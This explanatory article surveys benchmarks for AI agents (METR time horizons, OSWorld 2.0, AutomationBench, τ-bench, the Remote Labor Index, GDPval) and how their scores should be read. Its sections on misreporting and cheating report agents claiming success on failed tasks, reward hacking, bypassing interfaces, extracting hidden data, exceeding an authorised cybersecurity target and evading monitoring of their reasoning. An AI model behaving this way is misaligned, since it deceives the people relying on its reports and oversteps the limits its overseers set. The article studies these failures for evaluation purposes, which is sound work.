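In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers marked them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that none of the designs was good enough to be useful to the researchers. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Faisal repeats both findings but introduces them by saying that no model cleared the bar, which cannot be right if one of them was above it.

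The two findings are compatible if a design could be sound enough to pass as a reasonable attempt and still measure nothing that METR wanted to know. Faisal seems to read the results this way when he distinguishes promising designs from usable ones. On that reading, the models improved a good deal in a year, but a research group that relied on them for its evaluations would still have had no usable evaluations to run.

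In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument is a different skill from writing one. Researchers use a similar skill when they choose between two plausible explanations of a result and can't quickly test which is right.

Neither result can go on the time-horizon chart, because a rise from one grade to the next, such as to "borderline above the bar", can't be converted into a doubling time. There are also few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The results so far suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at coding and are improving at both, but it is unknown how long the gap will last.

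### How good the human times are

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, and METR treats those times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. The reanalysis, published on 29 November, accounted for the small number of people who tried each task, their failures, and the tasks that nobody completed.

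Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, presumably because the times of the few people who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that people often fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value for a 12-hour estimate could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

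If METR's people were all twice as slow as typical experts, every model's measured horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The effect on forecasts would also be limited. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

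An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out. METR would then have underestimated the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

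METR's contractors also lack the background that an employee would bring to each task. METR accepts that this probably makes its times too long, but argues that the comparison is fair because the agent lacks the background too.

One critic thinks the chart makes progress look too slow. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate is the wrong standard, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An agent that succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks is already well ahead of METR's contractors. The essay instead compares agents' success rate with people's at each task length, and finds that agents reach the human level in early 2026 or, measured against stronger people, late 2026. It concedes that the human data are not good enough for an accurate prediction. Its general point is sound, but a contractor who gives up after a day on an unfamiliar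 task is a weak standard for "human level".

### Clean tasks, familiar tasks and false successes

When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it noted that models could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant, even though their time horizons had reached most of an hour. This is largely because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rated its original tasks for messiness and found that agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their whole output instead of running an automatic check.

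METR therefore largely agrees with its critics about the level of the horizons, and does not present 12 hours as a forecast of how an agent would perform in an office. The remaining disagreement is about growth. If horizons on messy work are shorter by a constant factor, they double just as quickly and reach a given length somewhat later, but if the gap is widening, the chart is a poor guide to when they will reach it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures from inside companies that the gap is growing.

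Developers may also be training for the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that decided how the leading models ranked at the time, and that most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting such skills. A company could buy similar practice material, and solving one or two more of the 14 tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The essay does not accuse anyone of doing this to improve a score, but argues that commercial incentives have the same effect.

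METR partly addressed this a little later by enlarging the suite. The number of tasks over eight hours rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the added tasks came from an existing METR collection of similar tasks, so they do little to address the worry that progress is concentrated in the fields that developers practise most.

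Reward hacking can also inflate the results. In January 2026, METR removed or repaired some tasks that were easy to cheat on, and its reviewers rescore runs in which they find cheating, but any cheating they miss counts as a success. The effect can be large because the curve is so flat. For the agent in the worked example, if one success in ten were false at every length, the true 50% horizon would be about 8.6 hours instead of 12. Missed cheating matters most on long tasks, because there are few of them and reviewers have far more work to read before deciding whether the agent really did the job.

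### Horizons in other fields

METR has applied the same method to benchmarks outside its own suite and found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. Across all economically valuable work, it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude, so one agent might manage days of one kind of work and only minutes of another.

Similar trends in many fields would be good evidence that the growth is not an accident of METR's tasks. The critic in Transformer's article disputes that these measurements are independent. Many of the human times in the other benchmarks are guesses by the task labellers, the tasks are unrealistic in much the same ways, and the leading companies train hard for all of them. Agreement among benchmarks that share the same faults is weaker evidence, so this is a fair objection to treating the other fields as confirmation.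 It does not explain why time horizons differ so much between fields, which is the more useful result for anyone deciding where to use an agent.

The method works poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried it on questions about videos, human time had little relation to whether a model succeeded, and METR doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. That makes sense, since a person may need an hour to watch a film and a second to answer a question about it. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and co-authors that found human time to be a weak predictor over a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This is a greater problem for the measure than a low horizon would be, because if a two-hour task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a ten-minute one, a manager cannot use length to decide which tasks to hand over.

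Mathematics suits the method better. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems and found it a robust way to rank models and to compare a model on its own with an agent. But the study treats each horizon as a summary of one benchmark, and its value depends on the people chosen for comparison, the type of problem and the mix of attempts. A horizon of several hours on these problems cannot be carried over to software, let alone to a refund that involves a customer, a payment system and an outdated policy.

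## Tests of tool use in simulated offices and computers

Researchers can test an agent on work like that refund by building a copy of the office. They fill mailboxes, accounts and folders with invented records, then give the agent a request. When it stops, a program inspects the records instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. Every agent starts from the same state, and no real customer loses money.

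OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional projects), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (typed commands) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (business workflows). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* labels the OSWorld figure a partial score, which includes credit for unfinished tasks. The Agents' Last Exam figure is evidently also a partial score, because the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives Astra a mean score of 59.3% but a pass rate of 34.2%. AutomationBench gives no credit for unfinished tasks, so the gap between Astra's OSWorld and AutomationBench scores is not evidence that it is better at operating a desktop than at running business workflows. The AGI Society listed these figures side by side without noting that they were scored differently.

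### Operating a desktop

The original OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, runs a full operating system inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how the agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, and responds with mouse movements, clicks and key presses. When it stops or runs out of steps, a script inspects the machine to decide whether it succeeded. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. In 2024 the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By June 2026 several models scored about 85% on a corrected version, according to R&D World (2026).

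XLANG Lab, a research group, then built a much harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent still works from screenshots but can also write and run code. The researchers built 31 websites for it to use, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In some tasks a new message changes the requirements partway through, and in others the agent has to ask a simulated user for a missing fact. Scoring programs compare the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task. An AI model judges what the programs cannot, which accounts for 12% of the total score.

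At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8%, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. Success rates were lower on longer tasks, as one would expect when small errors multiply over many steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes.

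Scores rose quickly after that. Snorkel AI, a data company that hosts leaderboards, lists Claude Opus 5 as completing 44.3% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports partial scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.1, using only the tasks that work without the internet. Astra had scored 72.6% on the earlier version, so changes to the test probably account for some of the difference between that score and Fable's 89.3%. An agent can also get a high partial score while completing very few tasks. If every task had 27 equal checkpoints, an agent that missed three on each task would score 89% without completing any of them.

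Even among tasks that people should finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents at launch. In one of these tasks, a pop-up advertisement drifts around a hotel booking page. A person can close it easily, but the agent chooses where to click from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time it clicks. METR's link between human time and agent success comes mostly from software tasks, and this result is a good reason not to assume that the link is as strong for desktop work.

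### An expense claim in 493 steps

One of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks is similar to the disputed invoice. An employee who attended a conference in San Diego and gave a talk at Stanford asks the agent to claim back the costs. In one recorded run, the agent did the following.

1. It read the company's travel policy, which gives an account code for each type of expense.
2. It searched the inbox for receipts for the conference, the flights and two places to stay. One receipt listed four nights at $461.50, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent had to pick the right number out of several.
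3. At step 139 it opened an old expense report to find the employee number, which was not in the request or in any email.
4. At step 249 it filtered the bank records and found four travel charges to compare with the receipts.
5. At step 274 it ran a short program that put screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It filled in five lines of expenses, attached the documents, chose an approver and submitted the claim at step 492.

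The claim scored 0.76 out of 1. The location for the daily allowance was wrong, and some images were missing from the attachments. The agent had read the relevant policy pages more than 280 steps before it began to fill in the form. It did nearly all the work, but the run counts as a failure under the strict measure, and a finance department would probably send the claim back.

### Business rules and misleading records

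*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on workflows that cross several business programs. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, which connects such programs for its customers. The agent works through two tools rather than a screen. One searches the documentation of 47 simulated applications, and the other sends requests to them, for example to read a spreadsheet or create a calendar event.

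In one task, two meetings clash, and the agent must consult a policy to decide which to mark as rescheduled, then post a summary in a chat channel. The policy gives priority to meetings with a top executive. An outside partner has written to ask for the opposite, but the policy requires staff to ignore such requests. Other meetings have similar names or appear to be at the same time. The scoring program makes eleven checks, and an agent that fails any of them scores zero. Six of the checks are for things that should not have happened, such as a change to the wrong meeting.

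In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By November, according to Anthropic, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%. This is rapid progress on a fixed kind of problem. But the scores do not estimate the share of business workflows that agents can handle, because Shepard and Salimans modelled the tasks on workflows that had drawn complaints from Zapier's customers, and made them harder if the models of the time found them easy. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

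Hints about which functions to call raised small models' scores on the hard tasks to 80–100%, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right records and functions rather than carrying out the actions. Agents often looked in the customer database for something that was in a spreadsheet, or handled only some of a list of twelve emails and then reported that they had finished. Opus 4.7 claimed success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

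### From a mock software firm to professional projects

TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in December 2024, simulates a software company. The agent can browse the company's internal websites, write code and send messages to simulated colleagues. *ShellBench* (2026) describes TheAgentCompany as having 175 tasks scored by weighted checkpoints. The best agent at launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of the tasks, and an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 30% in 2025.

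In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands and reads text in a terminal, and a program then checks the state of the machine. Scores are hard to compare over time because the tasks change with each version. The same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 84.3% on version 2.1, 34.1% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% on version 4.0. OpenAI reported a similar score for GPT-6 Astra, 57.9%.

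*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks from 55 professional fields, such as tax work, film editing and machining. Experts supplied projects they had already finished, often after days or weeks of work. The agent receives a virtual machine with the input files and professional software, and it can use both the screen and the command line. A program compares the agent's output files with an expert's version that the agent cannot see. Many tasks also have a condition that the result must meet to score anything. For example, a machining design scores zero if the cutting tool would collide with the workpiece, however accurate the rest is.

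The best agent at launch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 24.0% of the public tasks and none of the hardest group. Claude Opus 5.5 later passed 38.2%, with a mean score of 63.2%. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold, at least among well-built scaffolds.

| Test | Best completion rate at launch | Later best |
|---|---|---|
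| OSWorld | 12% (2024) | about 85% (June 2026, corrected version) |
| TheAgentCompany | 24% (2024) | 30% (2025) |
| AutomationBench | 9.9% (April 2026) | 53.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (June 2026) | 44.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 38.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 64.8% |

On the four newest tests in the table, the best agents still fail 35% to 62% of the tasks. Researchers design new tests to be difficult for current models, so agents will nearly always score low on some test. How quickly agents improve on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence of progress.

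### Succeeding every time

A score called pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats its successes. It is the chance that *k* tries at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time on every task, while another always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 60% on single tries, but at *k* = 8 the first scores 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, and the second still scores 60%. A manager can give the second agent the tasks it is good at without checking its work, but has to check everything the first one does.

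To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs, only 15 of the 210 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so the task contributes 7% to the score at k = 4.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of how often an agent solves the same task on every one of several tries. It tests customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent sees a written policy and messages from a customer played by another language model, and it can look up and change orders or bookings. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try but less than 25% of them on all eight tries. If its chance of success had been 61% on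 every task, it would have solved only 2% of them all eight times. It must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and many others only some of the time.

A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer act, so the agent has to guide them through steps such as restarting a phone. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that it scored 96.7% on the telephone-company tasks. Two months earlier, no model had scored above 49%. *Behold Mythos!* names Claude Fable 5 as a later leader. With an average of 96.7%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 76%, if failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 97%, if they are all on the same few tasks. The third version adds banking tasks in which the agent has to find its tools in the documentation, though Shepard and Salimans note that each task still stays within one application.

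Companies often publish the opposite measure, the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds. OpenAI reports that on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on one try and 99.2% within four. It failed every try on fewer than 1% of tasks, so nearly all its failures were on tasks that it could also solve. If tries at the same task are independent, these figures imply a pass^4, the chance that all four tries succeed, of between about 61% and 74%. Astra is excellent at this work when someone can recognise a correct answer among several, but noticeably weaker when every answer has to be right.

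Measuring an agent's consistency requires repeated trials of each task, even if its total score is stable. AutomationBench scores usually vary by no more than about a point between runs, but either of the two agents in the example could produce scores that stable, because chance successes and failures on hundreds of tasks mostly cancel out. Faulty tasks also make pass^k harder to interpret. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of banking, consulting and legal work, experts redid 96 tasks that they had not written or reviewed and found minor faults in 10%. If a fault makes the scoring program reject correct work, the agent appears to fail the task consistently.

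### Wrong plans and lost context

Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents that lacked specialist knowledge tended to write their own scripts instead of using the professional software they were given. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent that had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing wrote a program to generate the shape and revised it twice. The result looked right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35.

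A plan can also go out of date. In another task, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders while the manager posts rule changes in a chat. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes. They submitted many results with errors that a final check could have caught, so the share was not small simply because they had little to repair.

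Agents also lose information that they read early on, as happened with the expense claim. Difficulty finding things in long texts is probably no longer the cause. In a test where a model must pick the right one of eight similar passages from a text of half a million to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this ability only helps if the passage is still in the text, and a summary may have left it out. OpenAI now offers a setting in Codex that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. An agent with this setting could look up the travel policy again at step 290 if it recognised the need.

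### Cheating

METR's reviewers check for reward hacking before publishing a time horizon, but many benchmarks use only a program to score agents, so undetected cheating inflates the scores. In ordinary work the consequences are worse, because the job is left undone but recorded as finished.

Test designers try to close loopholes in advance. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grading program checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass. Shepard and Salimans ran training experiments on their own benchmark to see how models would exploit it. They also check for unwanted actions, so an agent cannot pass by emailing everyone in the company.

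Some shortcuts are harder to classify. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to play a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. It reached the required score by inserting a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. The task was meant to test whether an agent could react to a moving screen, which this success does not show, although a user who only wanted the score might be satisfied. Across 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%.

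Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they overstep their instructions. When OpenAI gave its models a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

OpenAI measured how often three models misbehaved on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate was 2.4% for Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Sol. Rates in ordinary use are probably lower, and OpenAI was comparing its own model with a rival's on a test it had designed. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's when testers told it to evade monitoring, so any misbehaviour by Astra may be harder to catch.

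An agent can also do what the user asked but cause damage that the scoring program does not check for. In OSWorld 2.0, one agent uploaded a software project and exposed a secret access key that was in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have one agent divide a job among others. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents. Teams do well at searching. R&D World reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. Some of that gain may come simply from doing more searches. Searching is also unusually easy to divide, because one agent's failed search doesn't harm the others'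 work. In the expense claim, by contrast, if the agent that read the receipts got a figure wrong, the error would end up in the form.

Another argument for teams is that one agent can check another's work, though agents are unlikely to make mistakes independently, even when different companies built them. Shepard and Salimans found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 29% of the tasks that Opus 4.7 solved, about three times its rate on the whole test. If models tend to succeed on the same tasks, they probably overlook some of the same faults too. Two checkers that each missed 10% of faults would then miss more than the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent.

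A teammate's faulty work may also mislead the checker, as wrong solutions in the prompt misled some of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. If so, a checker should do better when it works out its own answer before reading the teammate's.

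## Tests on paid professional work

Researchers invented the records and requests in the simulated offices. Another way to test whether agents can do paid work is to use work that somebody has already paid for.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the broadest test of this kind. The test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), has 240 projects. Most are samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, including video, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The professionals reported that the projects took more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth about $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

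Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the input files and must produce everything the client wanted without asking questions. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, judging as "a reasonable client" would. They accept the agent's work if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it as the commissioned work. They overlook a small flaw if the professional's version has a similar one. The automation rate is the share of projects for which most of the evaluators accept the agent's work.

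An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, and evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. That agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues also re-examined all the work that evaluators had accepted, and two of them rechecked a sample of 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections. Finding none in a sample that small is still compatible with a false-rejection rate of up to 5.8%.

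### One apartment, many files

In one project, a client wants a bathroom redesigned and an apartment furnished. The agent gets a scanned land-registry plan in metric units, some photographs and a few extra measurements. It has to produce:

- three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a sheet of materials and an editable 3D model;
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches;
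- plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation for one of those layouts;
- a clean technical drawing of the scanned plan, to scale.

The files also have to be consistent with one another. If the drawing has a door in the wrong place, all six furniture layouts may be useless. The images must show the same bathroom as the 3D model, because the builder will work from the model after the client chooses from the images.

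The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how three models from mid-2026 handled this brief. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block without surfaces. Claude Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed model of the three, but a client still would not have accepted its work.

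### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The table shows how the automation rate has risen. The last column gives the number of successes out of 240 that fits each rate.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
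| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Early reports, such as The Decoder's, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have fallen only to 14.6%. Some sources still give older figures, such as Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, which puts current scores "in the low single-digit percentages".

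Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time, money and tools. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and one of the scaffolds stopped after an hour by default. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose text costs more to generate. It also provided more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a graphics processor. Because agents accept their own output too readily, it had added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

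The Center for AI Safety changed the models and the conditions together, so its results cannot separate the two effects exactly. But GPT-5.5 had nearly all the improved conditions and still completed only 6.3% of projects. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same scaffold. Better models therefore probably account for most of the rise, although a critic and a long time limit may help a strong model more than a weak one.

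The November figures come from Anthropic. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by a single project, while Fable 5.2 leads both by nearly 50, far too many for chance to explain. Higher effort doesn't obviously explain the lead either, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high", which is below its maximum, and the other models at their highest settings.

Anthropic's table omits the judges and the scaffold, and the choice of judge can greatly affect the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On newer models it accepted far more work than people did, 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shape, and operating such software is one of the things agents do worst. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order,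 so it would be useful for comparing them.

### What succeeds and how the rest fails

Agents' successes in 2025 were mostly in sound, images, writing and simple code. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and designed two Halloween advertisements for a food business. They also wrote reports and programmed interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults reported in about 400 evaluations. Some work had more than one kind of fault. Quality was poor in 45.6% of cases, and 35.7% of the work was incomplete, as when a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Files were corrupt or unusable in 17.6%. In 14.8% the parts were inconsistent, as when a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. The agents could have caught many of these faults by checking their work, for example by playing the video.

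Newer models make mistakes that are harder to see. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version looks far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude and rounded. Many buyers would miss this flaw, though a jeweller would notice it.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the professionals and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. METR's time horizon depends on success falling with length, so it cannot be applied to this mixture of work as it is to software. For an employer considering an agent for a project, the type of work is a better guide than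 its length.

### GDPval

OpenAI introduced a gentler test, GDPval, in September 2025. According to CoinGeek, it compares models with industry experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that the occupations range from lawyers to nurses and mechanical engineers, and that one task is to answer a dissatisfied customer's email. Other experts in the same occupation see the model's work and the expert's side by side, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

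Scores rose quickly. GPT-4o had scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. When the test launched, GPT-5 scored 38.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder work, scored 82.3%, slightly less than the ordinary version, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

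Those are the latest win rates against professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of its next model, instead gives results on GDPval-AA, an adaptation of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA ranks models against one another using Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, so its results cannot be turned into a success rate against people.

Newer models do not always do better on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means Astra would lose about 56% of comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped working too soon.

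### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and 6.3%. On both tests, people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, so the gap between the two tests' scores must come from differences in the tasks or in the judging.

GDPval tasks supply the context and require one deliverable, typically a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Remote Labor Index projects also come with a complete brief, but they often require a set of matching files, and one bad file can make the whole project fail. As in long chains of steps, the chances of failure compound. A model with an 84.9% chance of matching the professional on each of 17 independent deliverables would match on all of them only 6.2% of the time. GPT-5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index is almost exactly the same, but this is a coincidence,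 since the projects were not chosen to have 17 parts.

The kind of work seems to be a bigger reason than the number of parts. Longer projects presumably tend to have more parts, and agents do no worse on them. Mazeika and colleagues note that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, which suit language models. They left content writing out of their own test because AI could already do many such projects. The projects they chose tend to involve drawings, 3D models, sound and video, which an agent has to look at or listen to before it can tell whether they are right.

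Neither score estimates the share of all office work that AI can do. GDPval's score is higher partly because it favours documents, and the Remote Labor Index's is lower partly because its designers removed some of the easiest work.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because many ordinary tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their own test covers fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where they expect those models to matter most. This is a sensible way to rank the leading models but would be a poor way to find out how much ordinary work agents can do, because it deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

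### What a fixed brief leaves out

The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that depend on talking to the client, such as tutoring, and has no second round for revisions. This makes the test easier than real freelance work in one way, because real clients change their minds while the test's brief stays fixed. It is also harder, because a freelancer who is unsure where the client wants the washbasin can ask, while the agent has to guess. Some of the professionals' files may also have gone through several rounds of comments, in which case evaluators are comparing an agent's first attempt with a person's revised work.

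Agents may be getting better at handling changed instructions and asking useful questions, but neither test would show it. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes treated a new instruction as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says GPT-6 Astra can take in a change without dropping the rest of the task, and can ask questions when the answer would alter the result.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out project management and other jobs that need a team. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, but he limits the term to intellectual tasks done on a computer and points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

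No one in these tests bears the consequences of an error, either. In the apartment project, the brief makes the contractor responsible for verifying every dimension on site. If an electrical plan is wrong and nobody notices, somebody has to pay to reopen the wall. A client who hires a professional is partly paying for someone who can be held to account. A test cannot measure that part of the service if it counts a wrong dimension and a dangerous one equally, as one failure each.

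The collection is also ageing while the market changes. Most of the projects with known dates were done in the five years before the test came out. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Agents could eventually complete nearly all the projects in the index while clients still paid people for work it doesn't include.

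### The cost of checking

Mazeika and colleagues also track how much agents could lower the price of the whole collection, a measure they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H,

where H is the professional's price for a project and A is the cost of the cheapest acceptable AI version, or infinity if no agent succeeds. For a failed project, the formula counts only the professional's price. It leaves out what the failed attempt cost and what somebody spent on discovering that it had failed. It is the saving available to a client who knows in advance which projects the agent will get right.

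A real client has to try the agent first and hire a person if the result is bad. If the chance of an acceptable result is *p*, and checking costs C, this saves money only when

p · H > A + C,

where A is now the cost of one attempt, good or bad. Take the median project, at $200. With a 15.8% chance of success the expected saving is $32, so an attempt that cost $50 would lose money before anyone had looked at it. With a 41.3% chance the expected saving is $83, which leaves $33 for checking. The 2025 agents were cheap, at $2.34 an attempt, but a 2.5% chance of success was worth only $5, and nobody will inspect a folder of drawings for the remaining $2.66.

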